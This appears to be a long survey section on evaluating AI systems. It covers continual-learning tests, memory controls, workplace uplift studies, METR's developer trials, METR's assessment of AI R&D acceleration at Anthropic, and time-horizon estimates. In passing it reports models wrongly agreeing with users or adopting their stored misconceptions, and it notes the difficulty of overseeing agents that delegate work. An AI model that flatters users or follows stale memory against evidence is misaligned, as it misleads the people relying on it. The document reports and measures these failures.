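*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) describes a larger test built from professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's assistant reviews an upgrade to a chip design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, checks the security of the result and writes a notice for customers. If the system fails an assignment, it can't continue to the next, and all later ones count as failed.

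The best of the 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.17% of the 600 assignments with one try at each. In a separate run that allowed feedback and a second try after a failure, it passed 47.67% and completed 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement across systems was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points, and its completed tasks rose from 8 to 23.

In the run with one try, Opus 5 passed 79%, 62%, 76%, 67% and 80% of the five assignments in turn, counting only the tasks still in progress at each stage. These rates show no steady decline, though the tasks that last to the end are probably the easier ones. The pass rate across all tasks falls from 79% on the first assignment to 20% on the fifth, but it counts every assignment the system never reached as a failure.

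These scores don't measure what memory adds. The gain on the second run combines the effects of feedback and an extra attempt. Even a system without memory can use the files and application records left from earlier assignments. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of knowledge carried between tasks would require resetting the scaffold before each task. Every system also did the tasks in the same order, so any improvement over the series could be due to later tasks being easier.

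### Ruling out other explanations

A positive gain shows that the system did better with its accumulated state, but not why. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends several controls. Suppose the bug-fixing system succeeds on 55% of bugs with its notes and retrieval, and the controls give these invented results:

| Control | Success rate | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No memory: reset before each bug | 40% | The model could already do the work |
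| Equal compute: reset, with as many tokens as the memory system | 43% | Extra computation caused the gain |
| Fixed document store: reset, with the project's documentation to search | 47% | Any source of background information would help |
| Full history: all earlier transcripts in the prompt | 52% | The past text itself helps, without any selection |

The total gain is 15 points, or 12 at equal compute. Experience adds 8 points more than documentation the team could have supplied on the first day, and selecting and organising past information adds 3 points more than supplying all of it. These differences overlap, so adding them would count some of the gain twice. The document store and full history also need the same token budget as the memory system.

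The reset has to include everything that could carry information over. In the sales task, for example, the agent's workspace survives between forecasts, so a saved program is part of its memory. To find out which part of memory helps, the evaluator can separately block new entries, block reading of old ones, and clear the store. If a vendor upgrades the model and its memory together, the evaluator can separate their effects by testing all four combinations of old and new versions, as with a model and a scaffold.

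Task order matters because scores can rise just because later tasks are easier. Suppose a system with memory solves 42% of the first half of a series and 60% of the second, while its reset copy solves 40% and 55%. The score with memory rose by 18 points, but its advantage over the reset copy grew only from 2 points to 5. Even that increase could arise because notes are more useful on the later tasks. Running the series in several random orders lets the evaluator compare performance on the same task when it appears early and when it appears late.

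Some tasks depend on others, so where the order mattered, Asawa and colleagues shuffled problems only within each stage. They averaged five runs but ran the reset copy only once per system and task, so any luck in that run affects all five gains. Huang and Ma avoided this by averaging five reset runs too.

### Harms that an average can hide

Suppose a system handles 950 ordinary requests and 50 in which a stored belief conflicts with the evidence. Memory raises success on the ordinary requests from 70% to 76%, which adds 57 successes, but lowers success on the other 50 from 80% to 10%, which loses 35. The overall success rate still rises by 2.2 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore report results by type of request and count the tasks that got worse.

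Memory can improve a model's average performance but make it worse at a particular task. When Huang and Ma tested six memory methods on Gemini 3 Flash, all six had average gains, ranging from 8% to 20%. But all six reduced the model's poker winnings, from 1.64 times the larger forced bet per hand to between 0.45 and 0.95 times.

They also measured how often individual memory entries do harm. They froze each system's memory partway through a task series, removed one entry at a time and compared later scores with and without it. An entry counted as harmful if the 95% confidence interval for its effect was entirely below zero. Depending on the task, 12–13% of entries in Mem0 met this criterion, compared with 19–23% in ACE and 26–33% in two systems that write reusable skills. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%. Some entries had become outdated, while others relied on information that wasn't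 available later or didn't fit the new task. In the coding test, the memories came from one project and the later bugs from another, so its figures partly reflect poor transfer. The method can also miss harm from duplicates, because removing one wrong entry changes little if another contains the same error.

Memory can become more harmful as it accumulates. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports testing Mem0 on the same 50 questions after different numbers of training conversations. Mem0 scored 7.1 points higher than a reset copy after 64 conversations, but 10.4 points lower after 128 and 13.9 points lower after 256. An evaluator who stopped after 64 conversations would have concluded that memory helped. The memory store never reached its size limit, and periodically consolidating it cut its size by about half but did not make the final gain over the reset copy positive.

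Personal preferences create a different problem. If an assistant remembers that a user has owned bitcoin for years, it can reasonably skip the basics when the user asks how to buy some. But that memory isn't evidence that bitcoin is a good investment, and it is irrelevant to advice about a CV. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) cites a test of 18 leading models in which the median model wrongly brought a memory into an unrelated subject in 53% of cases and wrongly agreed with the user in 97.8% of cases.

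In experiments with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, memories misled the model in 91.7% of cases where a stored claim conflicted with evidence in the prompt. Without memory, it made this error in none of these cases. On questions with an objective answer, it adopted a user's stored misconception 45.2% of the time. The test designers chose these cases to provoke failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

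Liu and Ding also tried two filters that decide which memories enter the prompt. The filters lowered the overall failure rate by 6.7 and 8.8 points, but stored claims still misled the model in at least 82% of the conflict cases. With the filters, the model also failed to use a relevant preference more often, by 7.6 and 5.3 points. An evaluator who measures only harmful uses of memory would overlook these missed preferences.

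### Tests that last for weeks

Few of these experiments show whether a gain lasts. To find out, an evaluator can retest the system at intervals on the same kind of problem, using new versions so that it can't reuse an old answer. The invented results below cover eight weeks of tests on the bug-fixing system.

| When | Reset | Keeps its state | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work on the project | 40% | 40% | 0 |
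| Week 2, after 50 bugs | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Week 6, after a month on other projects | 40% | 52% | 12 |
| Week 7, a day after the project changes its database | 40% | 34% | −6 |
| Week 8 | 40% | 50% | 10 |

By week 6 the system has kept 12 of its 20 points, or 60% of the original gain. In week 7 it follows an old note to the wrong database and does worse than a system with no memory. By week 8 it has partly recovered. A single test at the end would have shown a gain of 10 points, but not the earlier decline or the week 7 failure. The evaluator should run each check on a copy of the memory, because otherwise the check adds entries to the original.

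Between checks, the evaluator should log the time elapsed, the entries added or changed, conflicts between them, user feedback, changes to tools or rules, and the resources used to maintain and search the store. The evaluator should record time and intervening work separately because a system might retain a skill through a month of little use but lose it after 200 similar tasks. After a change like the new database, the evaluator should also record how long the system takes to detect the change, how many errors it makes before recovering, and whether the update damages entries that were still correct.

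Such tests are rare partly because they are expensive. Opus 5's run with feedback on the Continual Learning Exam took 59 hours of working time and cost $721. Testing a single system on five task orders, each with and without memory, would take ten such runs and cost roughly $7,200. Asawa and colleagues kept their series short for similar reasons, and note that longer ones are also harder to validate. Models and outside services may also change over several weeks, so the evaluator should rerun the reset copy at every check.

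Studies of real users can last longer but often measure something other than the system's capability. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes a ten-week study of CareCall, a telephone system that checks on people's health, with 147 users and 1,252 calls. The system's memory of earlier complaints encouraged people to disclose more about their health, which is useful but doesn't show whether the system became better at its work.

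## Measuring AI in the work of organisations

A firm benefits from a more capable system only if it uses it, and it can get more out of an unchanged system by giving it more work. To measure AI's effect on an organisation, an evaluator therefore has to track whether the firm uses the licences it buys and whether that use produces results that someone wanted.

### From access to value

| Link | Typical measure | Why a rise may go no further |
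|---|---|---|
| Access | Share of staff with a licence | Many of them may never open the tool |
| Use | Weekly users, tokens per user | They may ask it only trivial questions |
| Work delegated | Share of tasks handed over, and how closely people supervise | Staff may have to redo the results |
| Output | Code merged, reports written, cases closed | Nobody may need the extra output |
| Value | Revenue, customers served, research progress | Other causes, such as demand, also move it |

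Official statistics mostly cover the top of this table. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20.0% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. A firm where one person uses AI to translate emails counts the same as one that sends most of its programming to agents, so the figure doesn't measure how much work has moved to AI. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, then widened the question to any business function. Joining the answers from before and after the change would make adoption appear to jump.

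The largest known gap is between output and value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may be in projects that haven't shipped yet, longer code that does the same job, or single changes split into several. Testing, review and decisions about what to build also take time that a coding agent doesn't necessarily save. Even useful new programs compete for the same users, which may limit downloads.

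*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise, which is some evidence that the extra code was not bad. But a target for pull requests gives developers a reason to make each one smaller. A constant share also means more reversions in total. If 4% of changes are reverted, a team that goes from 1,000 changes to 2,000 has 80 reversions instead of 40. Reversion rates also miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

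Maintainers often reject code for reasons that automated tests don't cover. METR's *Notes* estimates that maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the test-passing solutions that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks. That estimate dates from March 2026, so the share may have changed. A firm can measure how usable its own AI-written work is by recording how much of it staff accept, how much they rewrite and how long they spend on each.

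### Usage logs and autonomy

Researchers can use logs of an agent's sessions to measure how much work people delegate and how closely they watch it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed sessions in Claude Code. The 99.9th percentile length of unattended stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. So the most ambitious users were delegating much longer jobs, but the median stretch was still only about 45 seconds.

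The same study found that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. With experience, people seem to stop checking every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. An evaluator who treated interruptions as a sign of low autonomy would have concluded that experienced users gave the agent less autonomy.

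Unattended time also depends on how fast the model runs. If an agent takes 40 minutes to fix a bug in January and a faster version fixes the same bug in 20 minutes in June, measured autonomy halves even though people have delegated the same job. The log should therefore include an estimate of how long the work would take a skilled person. It would also help to record the type of task, the agent's permissions, the number of human corrections and whether anybody used the result.

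AI companies' usage data leave a lot out. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and its customers' agents often send separate requests that it can't join into one session. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT covered consumer accounts and excluded business ones, where much organisational use would be. Neither company can see what happens after a session, such as whether a colleague throws the work away. A firm's own logs can fill that gap, but they cover only that firm.

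### Four ways to estimate uplift

Uplift requires a comparison with what people would have achieved without AI. Four methods estimate this in different ways.

| Method | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which tasks or people get AI | People may refuse to work without it |
| Staggered rollout | Teams that get AI early against teams that get it later | Keen or fast-growing teams may go first |
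| Survey | Each person imagines working without AI | People judge this badly |
| Transcript analysis | Time spent with the agent against estimated time without it | People may never have done the task without AI |

Suppose a firm gives half its teams an agent in March and the other half in September. By August the early teams have gone from 50 releases a month to 70. The others, still waiting, have gone from 50 to 58. The estimated effect is

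$$(70-50)-(58-50)=12\text{ releases a month},$$

and not 20, because 8 of the extra releases would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown equally, which is doubtful if managers picked the most enthusiastic teams first. Drawing lots for the order would largely solve that. The estimate would still be too low if the early teams built tools with the agent and shared them with everyone.

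Transcript analysis takes little extra work because the transcripts already exist. An analyst estimates how long each completed task would have taken by hand and divides that by the time the person spent. METR tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff. It treats the result as an upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because agents make some tasks so quick that people do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand counts as ten hours of work, even if nobody would have drawn it without the agent.

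### METR's developer trials

METR's early-2025 trial is still the best-known experiment on this question. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. An evaluator can analyse such a trial with the equation

$$\ln T_i=a+b\ln E_i+\tau A_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

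where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $E_i$ is the developer's earlier estimate without AI, and $A_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not. Including the estimate removes much of the noise that comes from some tasks being longer than others. The effect of AI on working time is $e^{\tau}-1$, so a $\tau$ of 0.174 means that tasks took 19% longer.

METR found that AI made the developers in its study slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. The developers used early-2025 tools on code they already knew well, so the result is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

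METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR was mainly concerned about which developers and tasks the data left out. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

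Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to 4.5 hours each and the other four to one hour each, so the total falls from 50 hours to 31, a saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six to the trial, the measured saving is 10%, from 30 hours to 27. Because of this kind of selection, METR thinks its new estimates are probably lower bounds, and describes them as very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

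Agents also made working time harder to define. If a developer starts two agents and supervises both for an hour, recording an hour for each task counts the same hour twice.

METR is considering several other designs. Short, intensive and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to agree to work without AI. Fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing what to submit, though the tasks might be less realistic. Randomising by person instead of by task would stop participants from withholding particular jobs, but would probably put off even more people and would need a larger sample.

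### Why estimates of time saved mislead

In the 2025 trial, the developers believed AI had reduced their working time by about a fifth, when it had increased it by about a fifth, an error of about 40 percentage points. Even experts who have just finished a task can therefore be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. We shouldn't simply subtract 40 points from later surveys, though, because the tools and the people have changed.

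Asking how much AI speeds up work can also overstate the gain in value, because people may use AI for less valuable tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose that, without AI, a researcher would spend a 40-hour week on one analysis. With AI, the analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other ten on an interactive dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The researcher has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, a threefold speedup. But if the dashboard is worth a fifth as much as the analysis, the value of the week's work has risen only 1.2-fold.

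METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about both speed and value. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. Medians were between 1.4 and 2 on three differently worded questions about value, such as how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need as a replacement. On the question that METR repeated for different years, the median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 for March 2027. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, so the rise from 2025 to 2026 isn't a measured trend.

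Even the value estimates may be too high. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates or because they do different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and heavy users of AI may have been more likely to respond.

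METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about value across a company, since they may judge it more soberly than individuals judge themselves. Surveying the same people each year would also let researchers compare forecasts with later answers. Both changes would improve surveys, but researchers can only check whether the answers are right by comparing them with real work done without AI.

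### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can replace a paid professional on a complete project. Mazeika et al. (2025) built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video, data analysis and game development. The average project had taken a professional about 29 hours and cost about $630. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

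When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of the top score is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the lead. The rise since 2025 reflects better models, better scaffolds and larger budgets, and the index alone can't separate their effects.

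An AI that scores 41.3% could earn a much smaller share of the money if the projects it fails are worth more. Suppose that, out of 100 projects, it succeeds on 41 worth an average of $300 each and fails on 59 worth an average of $860 each. It would earn about 20% of the total, and the client would have to inspect all 100 results to find the good ones. On the other hand, a professional might finish many of the failed projects faster by starting from the AI's attempt, and the index gives no credit for that. The index also leaves out projects that need physical work or a conversation with the client.

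Work inside an organisation depends on knowledge that rarely fits in a brief. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capability index. Epoch is one small research organisation, but others could run similar tests by saving real assignments, hiding who did them and asking the usual managers to judge the results.

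### AI developers as the organisation being measured

Uplift matters most at the companies that build AI. A law firm that becomes more productive with AI can handle more cases, but an AI developer may also finish its next model sooner, which may raise its productivity again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal this effect and that direct evidence from inside the companies is needed.

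Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. Others at METR disagree with the argument, which assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same thing, an eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in what the code does.

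More productive researchers don't speed up progress in proportion, because they still have to wait for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{rate of progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}.$$

Here $L$ is research labour, whether human or AI, and $C$ is the computation available for experiments. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

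Anthropic once estimated that its staff had become about four times as productive, but said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times more uplift than it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the second estimate and guesses that a fivefold speedup of labour would be enough. In the formula above, a true fourfold gain would more than double the rate of progress. Anthropic's fourfold figure probably reflected faster work on chosen tasks rather than four times as much useful research.

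Anthropic's surveys were a weak basis for such numbers. The surveys for two earlier Claude models had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Mythos was a 130-person poll on the company's chat system. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing.

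### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how each company divides its compute. Anthropic published its own figures alongside the methods, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify them.

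Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that Anthropic distinguishes work in which AI collaborates with people from work in which it leads and makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction to take. The share of work that involves AI in any way would therefore be higher than 26%.

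The share of work that AI leads depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks. AI leads 26 of them, which would each take a person two hours, and people lead the other 74, which take 20 hours each. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work measured in human hours. If the company splits AI's tasks into smaller ones, the first figure will rise but the second will stay the same. To keep the figures comparable over time, the company needs to keep the unit and the rule for "leading" fixed, and to re-score a sample of old work if either changes.

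The measures include oversight because an agent may pass dozens of tasks to other agents, and people can easily lose track. Compute is one of the easiest inputs to verify, and how a company divides it shows what the company is actually working on.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer list of measures, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and the capital share, which is the share of research spending that goes to things like compute instead of people. Replacing researchers with AI should raise the capital share, but so would a rise in the price of chips. The measures work best in combination. If a company uses AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while people also find more defects in AI's work, that is a stronger warning than either change alone. Chan and colleagues also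 want companies to compare safety teams with other teams, since AI could speed up capabilities work more than safety work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure AI's effect on research from inside Anthropic. It placed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff there for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

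METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate varies a lot with the analysis:

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
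| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and that adding newer models, including internal ones, raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

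It is even less certain how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR guesses that most of it is, perhaps 80%. On that guess, if Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a part in late 2025.

Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below 50% because Anthropic would also have had good reason to increase its compute for experiments. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can run many more small experiments without scaling up the training of its main models. If labour and experimental compute both doubled relative to their old trends, the pace would double in Greenblatt's formula. Labour would account for only 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and some of labour's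 part could come from hiring people. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI gave it more ideas to test, one could reasonably credit AI with some of the gain from compute too. Publishing the growth of experimental compute and headcount would narrow the dispute.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

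Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case therefore rests mainly on the benchmark index and METR's judgment, although METR relied more on other evidence. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

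METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations, so the pressure on it comes from its need for access, not from fees.

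In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

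## Putting the gains on a common scale and following them over time

A better scaffold might add 12 points on a coding benchmark, while persistent memory might save a third of the queries in a database task. Comparing these gains requires a common unit. Evaluators have tried three: the training compute that would give the same improvement, the length of task a system can complete, and a score on an index built from many benchmarks.

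### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement made without retraining. Epoch AI's 2023 review of such improvements calculates it in four steps:

1. Measure the score $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
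3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the improvement would need to score $p^*$.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Both models should use their training compute as efficiently as possible. If the first is badly trained, the calculation will be wrong, because a little extra compute, used well, would raise that model's score a lot.

The third step is the hard one. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds $s$ points and the improvement adds $g$ points, the gain is

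$$\frac{C'}{C}=10^{g/s}.$$

When tenfold compute adds 10 points, a 7-point improvement is equivalent to using $10^{0.7}$, or about 5, times the compute. Near the benchmark's ceiling, tenfold compute might add only 2 points. The same 7 points are then equivalent to $10^{3.5}$, or about 3,000, times the compute, which may be far more than anyone has used for training. The conversion also magnifies measurement error. If the true improvement could be anywhere from 4 to 10 points, the first estimate ranges from 2.5 to 10 times the compute, and the second from 100 to 100,000 times.

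The table gives some of Epoch's estimates as historical examples. They come from models that are now several years old, so the values aren't reliable for current systems.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, with five tools | Above 20 on factual, mathematical and time questions | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, with a web browser | Above 13 on one question-answering benchmark | Unchanged |
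| Asking the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| LATS, a coding agent | Above 10 on one coding benchmark | About 80 times |
| Rating 100 solutions and submitting the best | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | Above 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | Unchanged |

Most of the values are lower bounds because Epoch relied on published cases in which a small improved model beat a larger plain one, rather than running its own experiments. Toolformer, for example, scored higher than GPT-3, but this doesn't show how large a plain model would have had to be to match it. Toolformer, WebGPT and InstructGPT all needed some further training.

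Epoch recently estimated that newer reinforcement learning lets $20 million of pretraining match $200 million. That is a roughly tenfold gain in pretraining compute, though this gain too comes from training.

Each gain should be reported with the increase in inference compute it required. At MIRI's exchange rate, in which 25 times as much inference compute replaces a factor of ten in training compute, an 80-fold increase in inference compute should be worth about 23 times the training compute. The model might therefore have matched or exceeded LATS's gain of more than 10 by using the same compute in some simpler way. MIRI's rate comes from other models and tasks, so this is only a rough check.

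Gains on narrow tasks don't multiply. Suppose a calculator is worth 20 times the training compute on arithmetic, and a browser is worth 13 times on factual questions. A system with both tools still gains 20 times on arithmetic, 13 times on factual questions and perhaps nothing on translation. More training compute would help with all three, so the product, 260, doesn't describe the system's overall gain. Two improvements can also correct the same mistakes or make each other more useful, so their combined effect has to be measured on each benchmark. In Epoch's examples, careful data cleaning was worth more than 67 times the compute on mathematics benchmarks, and more than 2,000 times when combined with a majority vote among several answers. On broader science benchmarks, the figures were about 5 and more than 6.

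To measure the gain properly, an evaluator needs plain models of several sizes from the same family. Developers have these from their own scaling experiments. Outsiders usually have them only if they work with an open model family, and results from that family may not carry over to a larger commercial model.

### How METR measures time horizons

Human time is easier to picture than training operations. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The method behind such figures comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

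*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's public data cover 228 tasks, mostly in software. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. If two people succeed in 2 hours and 8 hours, the human time is 4 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a valid measurement this way and used an expert's estimate.

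METR then runs each AI system on the tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success $p$ on a task of length $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t.$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how capable the system is, and $\beta$ how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

If a system solves half of eight-hour tasks and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, its 80% horizon is 2 hours, because reaching odds of 4 to 1 requires halving the task length twice. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so its 99% horizon is only about 5 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

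A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How firm the estimates are

Human completion times are a large source of uncertainty in the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

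The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all the tasks equally cancels out. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. For example, if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the human times for long tasks would be too short, and the growth in horizons would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

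Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found a different problem. Among METR's tasks, those that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach did.

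They also plotted the underlying ability scores without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its times in minutes are misleading.

The estimates become very noisy at the top of the range because the suite has few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks are more often guesses, and the best models solve nearly everything in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

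A model's fitted horizon can also fall when its results improve. *General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) gives an example in which the data are edited so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed. Its 50% horizon then falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve starts higher but is steeper, and so crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Evaluators should therefore publish success rates by task length along with the horizon.

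### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a larger set of tests. On November 20, 2026, it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work.

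*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, horizons would reach 40 hours in just over six months, so the new estimate roughly fits the trend. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because the interval around Opus 4.6's estimate already extends beyond 40 hours.

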